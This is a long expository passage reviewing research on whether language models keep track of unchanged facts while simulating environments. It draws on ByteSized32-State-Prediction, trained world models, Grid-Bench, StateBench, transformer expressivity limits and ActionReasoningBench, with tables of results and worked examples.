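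Wang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a dataset called ByteSized32-State-Prediction. They took 31 games, each built around a scientific or everyday idea such as boiling water or mixing paint. For each game, they followed a winning playthrough and tried every valid action along the way, which produced 76,369 transitions from one state to the next. They tested GPT-4 on a sample of 2,954 transitions, using a version from January 2024, so its scores are not a guide to current models. The experiment is still useful because GPT-4 answered the same questions in two formats, and how well it seemed to track what stays the same depended heavily on the format.

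### Changes the player causes and changes that follow

Suppose a cup is in a sink and the player turns on the tap. The command itself changes one fact, switching the sink from off to on, which Wang and colleagues call an action-driven transition. The game then advances one time step and applies its rules about how objects behave, so the running water fills the cup. They call this an environment-driven transition. A stove in the same game stays the same throughout.

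The cup filling is an indirect effect of the player's action. Other environment-driven changes happen without any action. In one game, a young bird's food level drops by one at every time step unless someone feeds it. A model that assumes by default that things stay the same would get the bird's food level wrong unless it let the feeding rule override that assumption.

Wang and colleagues also classed each transition as static if the state stays the same or dynamic if anything changes. Taking an apple is a dynamic action-driven transition because the apple's location changes. If no rule then changes anything else, the environment-driven transition that follows is static. The sample contains up to ten static and ten dynamic action-driven transitions for each verb.

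GPT-4 predicted one step at a time, and in most conditions its prompt included the game's rules. One of the games' authors wrote some sets of rules, and GPT-4 wrote the others from the games' code.

### How much of the persistence comes from the format?

With the model-written rules, GPT-4 predicted the following shares of transitions correctly when it wrote out the full state and when it listed only the changed objects:

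| Type of transition | Full state | State difference |
|---|---|---|
| Static, action-driven | 73.0% | 89.5% |
| Static, environment-driven | 61.9% | 93.8% |
| Dynamic, action-driven | 76.1% | 75.2% |
| Dynamic, environment-driven | 44.1% | 49.7% |

The difference format raised accuracy by 16.5 points for action-driven transitions and 31.9 points for environment-driven ones when nothing changed, but the format had little effect on accuracy when something did change.

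This is largely because an empty list is the right answer to every static case in the difference format. GPT-4 also predicted half of the dynamic environment-driven transitions, so it was not just returning empty lists. GPT-3.5 came much closer to doing so. With human-written rules and the difference format, it got 74.2% of the static environment-driven transitions right but only 0.4% of the dynamic ones. In the full-state format, the figures were 22.0% and 12.5%. GPT-3.5's static accuracy was thus more than three times as high in the difference format, but this doesn't show that it was better at telling when nothing changes, because it almost never predicted a change correctly in that format.

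So part of the apparent persistence comes from the format. The size of that part is harder to estimate, because copying errors also lower the full-state score. A state contains about ten objects on average, so a model that copied each record with 95.5% accuracy and made independent errors would score about 63%, close to the 61.9% in the table.

Copying slips probably don't explain all the errors. In the full-state format, GPT-4 got 61.9% of the static environment-driven transitions right with the rules it had written, compared with 73.8% with human-written rules and 73.0% with no rules, even though the states were equally long in all three conditions. The lower score suggests that GPT-4 sometimes applied one of its rules when it shouldn't have and changed something that should have stayed the same. Yet the same rules did no harm in the difference format, where GPT-4 did best with them, at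 93.8%. Perhaps GPT-4 was more likely to alter an object when it had to write out the object's record anyway, but the scores aren't enough to tell.

The difference format can also make update errors more likely, because a model that leaves an object off the list misses any change to it. With human-written rules, GPT-4's accuracy on dynamic environment-driven transitions fell from 38.6% in the full-state format to 22.2% in the difference format. Wang and colleagues suggest that the more complicated answer format caused the drop.

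### Unchanged facts in a changing world

A transition counts as static only if the whole state is unchanged, so the static scores leave out most of what the frame problem is about. Turning on the sink is a dynamic transition, even though the stove and nearly everything else stay the same. If a model turned on the sink but also altered the stove, its answer would count as one wrong dynamic transition, just like an answer that left the sink off. Wang and colleagues divided errors by property, but only for properties that should have changed, so their results don't show how often GPT-4 altered a property that should have stayed the same during a dynamic transition.

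The difference format does test some of these facts, because the model has to rewrite the full record of each object it lists. In an example from the paper, the player puts a plate into a dirty mug. The game stores locations by listing what each container holds, so the answer must include new records for the player, who no longer holds the plate, and for the mug, which now contains it. The mug's new record must still list the mug as dirty and a sandwich as the source of the dirt.

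GPT-4's best score on dynamic transitions was 59.9% when it had to predict the effects of the action and the environment together. It did better on action-driven transitions alone (77.1% at best) than on environment-driven ones alone (49.7%). It handled most simple on-or-off properties well and made most of its errors on properties that require arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature or camera aperture. When it predicted both kinds of change at once, it tended to focus on the action and leave some environment-driven values unchanged, although it could update them when asked about the environment alone. A model that appears to copy an old value may therefore still be able to predict the new one.

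Four of the paper's authors also did the task, on five games chosen because GPT-4 had done worst on them, and were right 80% of the time. The paper gives GPT-4's average as 49%, but GPT-4's scores on the five games average only 39%. The human result is weak evidence about people in general, because there were only about 20 transitions per game and the participants had helped design the test. The authors also tried to choose equal numbers of questions that GPT-4 had got right and wrong, so its score partly reflects their selection. But they got 83% right on a photography game where GPT-4 got nothing right, so people can answer at least some of the questions it failed.

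### Training models to simulate an environment

GPT-4 was a general-purpose model that had to simulate the games from a prompt. Researchers have since trained language models, called world models, specifically to predict how an environment will respond to an action. They mainly use these models in place of the real environment when training or testing agents, which are systems that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. For example, an agent can practise shopping in a simulated shop without placing real orders.

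In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, as world models that predict an environment's reply from the session so far and the agent's latest action. To create the training data, they recorded GPT-4o acting as the agent in 40,000 sessions each of household tasks (ALFWorld), school science experiments (SciWorld) and text adventures (TextWorld), and in 70,000 sessions of online shopping (WebShop). For a fifth environment, in which agents call software tools (StableToolBench), they used 160,000 existing examples.

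They scored the models by exact match on the reply's text and on whether the task was complete, rather than on every value in a state.

| Exact match | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% | 48.9% |

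The trained model was far smaller than the prompted one but did much better in every environment. Some of this advantage probably comes from learning the wording of each environment's replies. GPT-5's score on SciWorld rose from 13.1% to 49.4% after it saw three examples, which are unlikely to have taught it much science. In TextWorld, several different sentences can describe the same state, so Li and colleagues treat exact match there as a lower bound.

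ALFWorld and SciWorld are also favourable cases because their rules are fixed and the world model starts with a full description of the initial state, which can include things the agent can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. But when Li and colleagues changed the layout in ALFWorld or introduced new types of room, agents still succeeded about as often in the simulation as in the real environment, so the model hadn't just memorised particular rooms.

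Two of the same researchers later led a survey of the field, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). According to the survey, the choice between full-state and difference formats depends largely on how long the state is. A web page can run to thousands of tokens, while a click typically changes only a few elements, so many systems for the web predict just the change. One of them, DynaWeb, predicts a description of what changed and then applies it to the old page to get the new one. As in STRIPS, the rest of the page persists because the system starts from the old page. In another approach, the language model writes a program that simulates the environment. A variable in a program keeps its value until an instruction changes it, so the language model doesn't have to preserve anything itself. Both designs may well produce good simulators, but we can learn little from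 their success about whether the language model has an inertia default.

### Qwen-AgentWorld and the temptation to copy

The largest recent effort is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team. It describes two world models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, that simulate seven kinds of environment as text, including search engines, command-line terminals and Android phones. The team trained the models in three stages, using more than 10 million recorded interactions. In the first stage, the models learned to predict the environments' replies and were also trained on texts about subjects such as law and medicine. In the second, they learned to reason in writing before each prediction. In the third, reinforcement learning rewarded predictions that scored well with a judge model and, for some examples, with automatic checks.

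While preparing the data, Zuo and colleagues removed steps in which a recording of a graphical interface showed no change after an action. Typically the system had been slow to respond, and training on these steps would teach the model to copy the previous state whatever the action was. Removing them is reasonable when the recording is misleading. But some actions really do nothing, such as a tap on an empty part of the screen, and a filter based only on lack of change will remove those steps too. A model trained on the remaining data may have seen too few cases in which the right prediction is that everything stays the same.

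The team tested the models on AgentWorldBench, its own benchmark of 2,170 steps from real sessions. GPT-5.2 scores each prediction against the real reply for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The larger model averaged 58.7 out of 100, compared with 58.3 for GPT-5.4 and 57.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. A lead of less than half a point on the team's own benchmark is too small to show that the larger model is the better simulator. Training had a clearer effect, raising the smaller model's score from 47.7 to 56.4 and the larger model's from 54.7 to 58.7. Every model did worst at simulating a search engine, where the best score was 37.8, because a good simulation requires knowing what is on the web.

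Of the five ratings, consistency comes closest to measuring persistence. It covers both whether a reply agrees with earlier steps and whether it agrees with itself, so a high rating doesn't reflect persistence alone. The judge also accepts any plausible value for details that existed before the session began, such as the version number of an installed program, since the model can't know the real one.

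### Building on earlier predictions

The exact-match scores above come from tests in which the model sees the real history before each prediction. In a full simulation, the history consists of the model's own earlier predictions, so assuming by default that things stay the same can make an error last. For example, if a model wrongly describes a drawer as empty and then correctly assumes that nobody has touched it, the model will keep describing the drawer as empty.

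Wang and colleagues estimated that a simulator with 59.9% accuracy per step would get ten steps in a row right less than 1% of the time. This assumes that every step changes something and that errors are independent. Li and colleagues measured long simulations directly. An agent carries out a task inside the world model, and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment to see whether they work there. They define

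consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate of the agent when it works in the real environment

Averaged over seven agents, the ratio for the trained Qwen model was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop. The model had trouble guessing which products a search would return. When the simulation began with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o in WebShop rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. This suggests that the model mainly lacked information about the shop, and could keep track of it fairly well once it had it.

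The ratio also depends on the agent. Weaker agents often reach situations that were rare in the world model's training data, which came from GPT-4o. In SciWorld, GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 when Li and colleagues trained the world model on sessions from four agents instead of GPT-4o alone.

The ratio can be high even when the predicted states contain many errors, because an error does no harm if the agent never relies on the fact in question. The trained Qwen model had an exact match of 70.6% in TextWorld. If errors were independent, fewer than one 20-step run in 1,000 would be perfect, yet the model's ratio there was 0.92. Exact match counts differences in wording as errors, which probably explains some of this gap. The ratio can also exceed 1. GPT-4o-mini solved 7.7% of the ALFWorld tasks when it worked in the real environment, but 9.7% when the researchers replayed in that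 environment the actions it had chosen inside the Llama world model.

A prediction can also match the real text almost perfectly and still be useless to the agent. Li and colleagues' survey describes such cases in WebShop, in which the predicted page leaves out the product the agent is looking for. The omission would barely lower a text-similarity score, but it could make the agent abandon the right page.

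### When the agent comes back

ByteSized32-State-Prediction tests predictions about every object in the game, but only one step ahead. World models are useful over many steps, but they usually predict only the next observation, the part of the state that the agent can see. This limits what a test can show about persistence.

Suppose an agent puts an apple in the fridge, closes the door and walks to the living room. The correct next observation describes the living room and doesn't mention the apple. A model that has lost track of the apple can still predict this correctly, and can keep doing so until the agent opens the fridge again. Predicting the next observation therefore tests persistence only when that observation depends on something the agent left earlier.

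If returns are rare, a high score may hide a lot of failures. Let A be the model's accuracy over all steps and r the fraction of steps that are returns. In the worst case, every error falls on a return, so

accuracy on returns ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/r

If 5% of steps are returns, a model with 95% accuracy overall could get every return wrong. The trained Qwen model's accuracy on ALFWorld was 99.87%, so it must have got at least 97% of returns right if they made up 5% of steps, and at least 87% if they made up 1%. On SciWorld, its accuracy was 98.6%, so it must have got at least 72% of returns right if they made up 5% of steps, but it could have got every return wrong if they made up 1%. The scores combine all steps, so we can't tell which case applies.

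When the agent returns to something it has already seen, a model may describe it correctly just by copying, because the prompt includes the history. If nobody has touched the fridge, the model can repeat the earlier description of its contents. A better test would also include sessions in which the agent looks into the fridge, takes out the apple and closes the door. When the agent comes back, a model that repeats the earlier description will wrongly say the apple is still there. A tester could avoid this problem by asking for the full state after many steps, as Grid-Bench does, but nobody can write down the full state of the web.

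In one example from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo and colleagues' model can't answer by simply repeating earlier text. An agent displays the contents of a file in a terminal and, several steps later, asks how many bytes the file contains. The model has to treat the file as unchanged and work out its length from the text it saw earlier. In its written reasoning, it counts the characters one by one, including the line breaks, and gets the correct answer, 53.

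In another example, the agent requests data from a web server on its own machine and passes the reply to a second program. The model reasons that Node.js, which the server needs, is missing, so the server never started. It predicts that the request will return nothing and the second program will fail with a particular error message. This prediction depends on an older fact that the agent isn't looking at. If Node.js was missing earlier in the session, the model has to assume that nobody has installed it since.

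Zuo and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples show that a trained model can rely on an older fact, but not how often it does so correctly. AgentWorldBench could give some idea of how often. For text-based environments, it includes the last steps of many sessions, where the reply depends most on earlier events, and its judge checks whether changes to files persist from one step to the next. But the main results average these steps with all the others, including first steps, which have no earlier interaction to remember.

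## How well is unchanged state preserved over many actions?

A model that predicts single steps well may still lose track of a world's state after dozens of steps. Grid-Bench, by Xu and colleagues, tests this by asking for the complete final state after up to 64 events. Six models were tested in September 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet.

### One event on a small grid

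Each grid has 252 or 256 cells, arranged in two, three or four dimensions. Each cell holds a whole number, where 0 means the cell is empty. About half of the cells are empty.

The operations fall into eight families. "Paint" replaces one value with another near a chosen cell, and "reflect" mirrors a box of cells. "Stencil" and "mix" replace cells with sums that depend on their neighbours. "Relabel" recolours a connected region, "layer" grows or erodes a region by one layer, "move" slides objects until something blocks them, and "compress" pushes the values in every line to one end and merges equal neighbours. Each history uses one family, along with some events that set a single cell.

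Here is a relabel event that gives the region at the top left the value 3:

```
before        after

1 0 1 2       3 0 1 2
1 1 0 2       3 3 0 2
0 2 1 0       0 2 1 0
```

The region is the top-left cell and every cell reachable from it using only horizontal and vertical steps onto cells with the same value. This event changes three cells. The other two 1s don't change because they aren't connected to the region.

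Suppose an earlier event had emptied the first cell of the second row. The top-left 1 would be cut off from the other 1s, so the relabel event would change only the top-left cell, and the second cell of the second row should still be a 1. A model that overlooked the earlier event would change that 1 to a 3. The scoring would count this as a persistence error, although the model's mistake was missing an earlier update to a different cell.

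There are 192 histories, eight for each combination of family and number of dimensions. The models had to predict the grid after 0, 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64 events of each history. Every question was a separate request containing the initial grid and all the events so far. The models could reason in writing, with up to 128,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together, but they couldn't run code or use any other tools.

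### From 192 correct grids to 25

The table shows how many of the 192 grids each model got completely right.

| Number of events | 0 | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 192 | 183 | 145 | 87 | 57 | 25 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 192 | 137 | 91 | 61 | 35 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 191 | 69 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| GLM-5 | 191 | 96 | 17 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 192 | 148 | 33 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
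| MiniMax M2.5 | 188 | 150 | 31 | 11 | 5 | 1 |

Results after one event are a poor guide to results after many. MiniMax M2.5 got more grids right than Claude 5 Sonnet after one event, but only about a third as many after eight.

A constant error rate per event could produce a decline like GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the model had the same chance of handling each event correctly, independently of the others, a chance between 95% and 97% would account for each of its scores from one event to 64. But results differ between families. GPT-5.6 Sol got 22 of 24 paint grids right after eight events, and at the same rate per event it should have got about 12 right after 64, but it got none. This comparison is rough, with only 24 grids per length, but it suggests that for some operations the model handles each event less reliably when there are more of them.

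Of the 25 grids that GPT-5.6 Sol got right after 64 events, 16 were relabel grids and eight were compress grids. Relabel and compress are two of the three families whose rules don't say that all other cells stay the same. The model therefore doesn't always need to be told this to preserve a grid, although the worked example in the relabel prompt still implies it. The relabel histories were also fairly easy, because the events chosen for the test rarely merged one region with another.

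Difficulty depends on more than the number of cells. After 16 events, GPT-5.6 Sol got 49 of 64 two-dimensional grids right, but only 21 of the three-dimensional ones and 17 of the four-dimensional ones, though all had about the same number of cells. In higher dimensions, a cell has more neighbours and its position takes more numbers to describe.

Exact-match scoring makes some of these failures look worse than they are. When GPT-5.6 Sol got a grid wrong, the median number of wrong cells was four after 16 events and 33 after 64 events.

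### What the models lose on unchanged cells

Accuracy on changed and unchanged cells shows where those errors fall.

| | Changed, 16 events | Unchanged, 16 events | Changed, 64 events | Unchanged, 64 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 99.0% | 73.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 92.7% | 98.6% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 68.0% | 89.4% | 39.6% | 73.1% |
| GLM-5 | 66.6% | 88.4% | 46.2% | 76.0% |
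| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 90.3% | 31.8% | 77.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 46.3% | 75.4% | 30.1% | 73.2% |

Every model did better on unchanged cells than on changed ones, both at these lengths and after 32 events. This doesn't necessarily show that persistence is the easier part of the task, because GPT-5.6 Sol still got 11.3% of the unchanged cells wrong after 64 events, and copying the initial grid would have avoided all of those errors.

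Copying would have got 51.0% of all the cells right on these grids, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 81.6%. The difference between a model and the copy baseline has two parts:

accuracy − copy baseline = (share of cells changed × accuracy on them) − (share of cells unchanged × error rate on them)

Relative to copying, GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 36 percentage points by updating cells correctly and lost about 6 by altering cells that should have kept their values. MiniMax M2.5 gained about 15 points and lost about 14, so its errors on unchanged cells cancelled nearly all of its gain. It scored 52.4% overall, compared with 50.9% for copying.

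Claude 5 Sonnet seems to do better than GPT-5.6 Sol after 64 events, but its scores there come from only the 58 readable grids it returned, compared with 191 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those 58 also have more empty cells than the grids the other models answered, so they may have been easier.

A larger difficulty is that some "unchanged" cells will have changed and then changed back. Suppose half of the cells are empty and the rest hold one of three values, as in several of the families. If a cell rewritten many times ends up with a random value, it will match its initial value about a third of the time. For copying to get 51% of the cells right, about 73% of them must have been rewritten, and nearly half of the "unchanged" cells would have changed and then changed back. The real events aren't random, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that many of the errors on unchanged cells after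 64 events could be missed updates.

Models can make persistence errors even when applying a single event. In an example from Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Mini made every change required by one layer event but left out a cell that should have kept its value. With only one event, the cell could not have changed and then changed back, so the model failed to preserve state that had never changed.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) avoids the problem of reversals by comparing each state that ChatGPT gave with the state before it. As the number of steps grew, ChatGPT more often made a correct value incorrect when the step described no change to it, and more often carried an earlier mistake forward. Only the first kind of error is evidence against an inertia default, since a model that leaves values unchanged by default would also preserve its mistakes. ChatGPT is older than the systems in Grid-Bench,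 but this result is more direct evidence that persistence errors become more common as a history gets longer.

### Overwriting a value and swapping two

Grid-Bench varies the number of events and the kind of operation, but the operations differ in too many ways to show why one history is harder than another of the same length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces a more controlled test called StateBench. Each problem sets starting values for two to 16 variables, then changes them through up to 64,000 assignments. The model has to work out the final values.

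The problems have four levels of difficulty, based on the algebra of how updates combine:

| Level | Example | What determines the final value of a |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | a is 4, and any later assignment repeats that a is 4 | any assignment to a |
| Overwrite | a becomes 2 | the last assignment to a |
| Increment | a becomes a + 5 | the last fixed value and every increment since |
| Swap | a and b trade values | the chain of swaps through which the value reached a |

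When one assignment overwrites another, the earlier one no longer matters. Increments all matter, but their order doesn't, so one can add them up, with sums wrapping around at a maximum value like the hours on a clock. Swaps are hardest because all of them may matter, and so does their order.

Suppose a is 4, b is 7 and c is 1. Swap a with b, then b with c, then a with b again:

```
             a  b  c
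start        4  7  1
swap a, b    7  4  1
swap b, c    7  1  4
swap a, b    1  7  4
```

The final value of a is 1, which began in c, although no swap involves both a and c. A reader who missed the middle swap would get both a and c wrong. If the last line had been "a becomes 1", a reader could have ignored everything before it.

StateBench measured this difference as the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final result. The median was 8% for the write-once and overwrite problems, and about 75% for increments and swaps. Most errors at the easier levels therefore don't affect the final result, because a later assignment overwrites the wrong value.

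The four levels are also closely matched. The overwrite version of a problem comes from a version that includes swaps, with each reference to another variable replaced by the value that variable held at that point. The same variables change at the same points in both versions, but only the overwrite version states the new values.

Four frontier models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) all did well on the write-once and overwrite problems. On increments and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance as the problems grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The problem types are matched on text length and number of changes, so neither can explain the drop on its own. The models had trouble when they had to work out a new value from earlier ones.

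The write-once level is the most relevant to persistence because no value ever changes. The frontier models' success there shows that a long text doesn't by itself make them lose track of a value. But the text keeps repeating the values, and a model can answer correctly by copying any mention of the variable, so the test doesn't show whether models keep track of a fact that appears only once. On the overwrite level, a model can also get everything right by copying the last mention of each variable.

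The boxes task is closer to the overwrite level, because the text names each object whenever it moves. Kim and Schuster's harder version is closer to the swaps, because the text doesn't list the contents of a box when someone moves them.

Wording also mattered, at least for the smaller models in the study, which did better on the same problems when they were written as "magic numbers" hidden in a passage than as instructions for a spreadsheet. If a model applied the same default to all facts, that they stay the same unless something changes them, its accuracy shouldn't depend so much on the wording, although one kind of sentence may simply be harder for a model to process.

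### Why a single pass has limits

The design of transformers, which nearly all current language models use, gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble with swaps. A transformer processes text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, all positions in the text can collect information from other positions at the same time, through a mechanism called attention. A longer text adds positions but not layers, so if the model has to answer immediately, it can carry out no more steps one after another for 10,000 events than for ten.

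The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that, under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve with "and", "or", "not" and majority-vote gates.

State tracking in general probably lies outside that class. The standard example is tracking the order of five objects through an arbitrarily long series of rearrangements. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) points out that this is easy for a machine that reads one rearrangement at a time, because it only has to remember the current order and update it. It is hard at a fixed depth because each rearrangement acts on the result of the last. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a transformer of fixed depth cannot track state for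 arbitrarily many steps unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and allows circuit depth to grow slowly with input length. Researchers widely believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

This limit concerns sequences of any length, so it doesn't imply that a particular model must fail at 64 events. Combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes six rounds for 64 events and 16 for 64,000. A model with several dozen layers might be deep enough for either, though training might not teach it this method.

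The limit also affects persistence much less than it affects change. When assignments overwrite a variable, a model only has to look up the most recent one to find the variable's value. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that an idealised transformer can do this with one attention layer. An untouched variable is no harder, because its most recent assignment is the one in the opening description.

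But this works only if the text shows which facts an event affects. In Grid-Bench, a relabel event names one cell, and the model has to work out the rest of the region from the current grid. It therefore can't tell whether a nearby cell stays the same without tracking what earlier events changed.

The StateBench study also compared small models with 275 million parameters, trained from scratch on problems with up to 256 assignments. The transformers learned the write-once and overwrite levels at those lengths, but became less accurate on much longer problems. They never fully learned swaps, even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet models, which read the text in order and update a running memory, did better. They remained accurate on the first three levels at up to 64,000 assignments. They also learned swaps perfectly at the training lengths, though not at much greater ones.

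The larger pretrained models did worse. Two models with 7 billion parameters, one a transformer and one a hybrid of the two designs, were right about 90% of the time on overwrite problems but performed at chance on swaps, whatever the length. The hybrid's design can track swaps in theory, so a suitable design is evidently not enough.

### How written steps help

If a model writes out its reasoning, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can carry out as many steps in sequence as it has tokens to write. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of tokens it writes grows only logarithmically with the input's length. If that number can grow polynomially, an idealised transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including tracking swaps.

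For the five objects, the model can write down the current order after each rearrangement, as in the table of swaps above. At each step, it then only has to apply one rearrangement to the order it has just written. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that transformers of fixed depth can solve this problem with such written steps but not without them, again assuming that the classes differ.

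The models in Grid-Bench could reason in writing, so the limit on a single pass can't fully explain their failures. Writing out the state can also introduce errors, because the model has to copy every unchanged value correctly each time. A record of all 256 cells after each of 64 events contains 16,384 values. To have an even chance of making no mistake, a model would need an error rate of about one in 24,000 values.

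The model could instead write down only the changes, as in state-difference prediction, and look up the latest entry for each cell at the end. This requires much less copying, but the model must then search its notes whenever an event depends on the current state. Grid-Bench's prompt asks models to reason concisely, so some might do better if they wrote more. Claude 5 Sonnet may instead have run out of tokens on some of the longest histories, where it often returned no valid grid.

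### Long histories in practical work

Tests based on ordinary computer work show a similar decline. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), agents carry out long data-analysis tasks in which each request builds on earlier ones. Their accuracy was nearly 47 percentage points lower in the last tenth of a task than in the first tenth. They did best at setting up an analysis, worse at revising it, and worst at returning to an earlier version, which requires undoing some changes while keeping everything those changes didn't affect.

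Longer tasks also involve longer texts, which could explain part of the decline. But *AgentLongBench* (2026), which tests agents over long sessions with tools, found that text length alone didn't account for their failures. The models had particular trouble tracking and updating values over many steps. Neither benchmark's headline accuracy separates persistence errors from update errors, so we can't tell how often the agents lost something that should have stayed the same.

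## Do models recognise changes that nobody states?

Someone carries a box from the hall to the kitchen. The box holds a red ball, and a hat lies on the hall floor. The text describes only the box moving, but the ball is now in the kitchen too. The ball's colour and the hat's location have not changed.

The ball's new location is an indirect effect, like the movement of a spoon when someone moves the cup it is in. The default assumption that facts stay the same (inertia) is wrong for the ball's location but correct for the other two facts.

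| After the move | Correct answer | Too much persistence | Too little persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the ball? | kitchen | hall | kitchen |
| What colour is the ball? | red | red | unknown |
| Where is the hat? | hall | hall | unknown |

The model with too much persistence makes an update error about the ball's location. The other model gets the location right but makes two persistence errors. The second model would score higher on a test that covered only the ball's location.

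Some facts stay true only because someone acts to keep them true. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) discusses a spring-loaded suitcase that will open unless someone holds it closed. The direct effect of holding it is that it stays closed.

A model can get the ball's location right by carrying forward only basic facts and working out the others from them. If it tracks "the ball is in the box" and "the box is in the hall", carrying the box to the kitchen changes only the second fact, and the two facts then imply that the ball is in the kitchen. The mistake arises when the model treats "the ball is in the hall" as a separate fact and keeps it after the box has moved.

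Ordinary instructions often leave changes unstated. A recipe may include the step "drain the pasta" without adding that the pot no longer contains water. Xu and colleagues mention three datasets that cover such changes. ProPara (2018) records whether each thing in a described process exists, and where it is, as the process unfolds. OpenPI (2020) adds other properties, with their values before and after each change. TRIP (2021) contains short stories about physical events, annotated with the objects' states, so a tester can check whether a model identifies an implausible story and whether it relied on the right evidence.

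### How ActionReasoningBench adds indirect effects

Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024), in *ActionReasoningBench*, were, to their knowledge, the first to include rules for indirect effects in a benchmark on reasoning about actions. They took eight small worlds from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs:

- Blocksworld: a hand stacks and unstacks blocks.
- Depots: hoists and trucks move crates.
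- Driverlog: drivers deliver goods by truck.
- Grippers: a robot with two grippers carries objects between rooms.
- Mystery: vehicles carry cargo with limited fuel and space.
- Satellite: satellites turn, calibrate their instruments and take images.
- Spanner: a man collects spanners and tightens nuts.
- Visitall: a robot visits every place on a grid.

Each test question gives the rules of the world, its initial state and a sequence of 1, 10 or 19 actions. A planning program finds the sequence, and a logic program computes the state after every action. Templates turn the results into questions, which Llama 3.1 70B rewrites in more natural English. A fluent-tracking question asks for all the properties of one object in the final state, sometimes including negative ones such as "not on the table". The true/false version lists some properties and asks whether they hold.

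To add indirect effects, Handa and colleagues wrote rules that make some properties depend on others. In Blocksworld, these form a chain with four levels:

1. A block is clear if nothing is on it and the hand isn't holding it.
2. A block is stable if it is clear and on the table.
3. Someone can paint a block if it is stable and the hand is empty.
4. A block is on display if someone can paint it and no other block is on it.

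In one of their examples, block b3 sits on b7, which sits on b6. Block b2 stands alone on the table. The hand then lifts b3 off b7.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The hand is empty | yes | no |
| b7 is on b6 | yes | yes |
| b7 is clear | no | yes |
| b2 is stable | yes | yes |
| Someone can paint b2 | yes | no |
| b2 is on display | yes | no |

Nobody touched b2, but it is no longer on display because the hand is now full. A model that carried forward every property not mentioned in the action would get the last two rows wrong.

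### Scores with and without indirect effects

The table below shows the percentage of written answers each model got right without the added rules, after one action and after 19. Handa and colleagues also trained a copy of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, on questions from the benchmark.

| Category | What the question asks for | GPT-4o | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | Llama 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
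| Fluent tracking | one object's properties | 88, 67 | 71, 67 | 31, 28 | 77, 67 |
| State tracking | the whole state | 73, 76 | 64, 51 | 29, 16 | 76, 65 |
| Effects of actions | what one further action changes | 83, 77 | 68, 47 | 20, 15 | 61, 62 |
| Action executability | which actions are possible, or the first impossible one | 27, 42 | 33, 30 | 8, 8 | 31, 38 |
| Numerical | a count, such as the number of possible actions | 11, 10 | 4, 8 | 7, 6 | 9, 6 |
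| Composite | a combination of the other kinds | 65, 60 | 43, 38 | 25, 9 | 72, 49 |
| All questions | | 60, 57 | 46, 39 | 22, 12 | 61, 48 |

The models were much better at describing a state than at counting things in it. On the true/false questions, where guessing should be right about half the time, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.3% after one action to 72.3% after 19. Llama 70B's fell from 77.8% to 68.2%, Llama 8B's from 66.4% to 56.6%, and the trained model's from 87.8% to 84.6%.

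Handa and colleagues added indirect effects to the first three categories and tested GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Share correct with indirect effects | 1 action | 10 actions | 19 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, written answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o1-preview, written answers | 25.0% | 23.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o, true/false | 81.0% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| o1-preview, true/false | 85.7% | 78.6% | 71.4% |

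GPT-4o got none of the written answers right in any of the three categories, while o1-preview got 18.4% right overall. The published margins of error imply that o1-preview was right on seven of 38 questions (three on state tracking, three on effects and one on fluent tracking). With so few questions, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 33%.

GPT-4o's score of zero also overstates how much it struggled, because a written answer counted as correct only if the properties it gave were right as a whole. GPT-4o answered about 65% of the true/false questions correctly and o1-preview about 80%, but o1-preview's figure excludes the longer state-tracking questions, which it did not answer.

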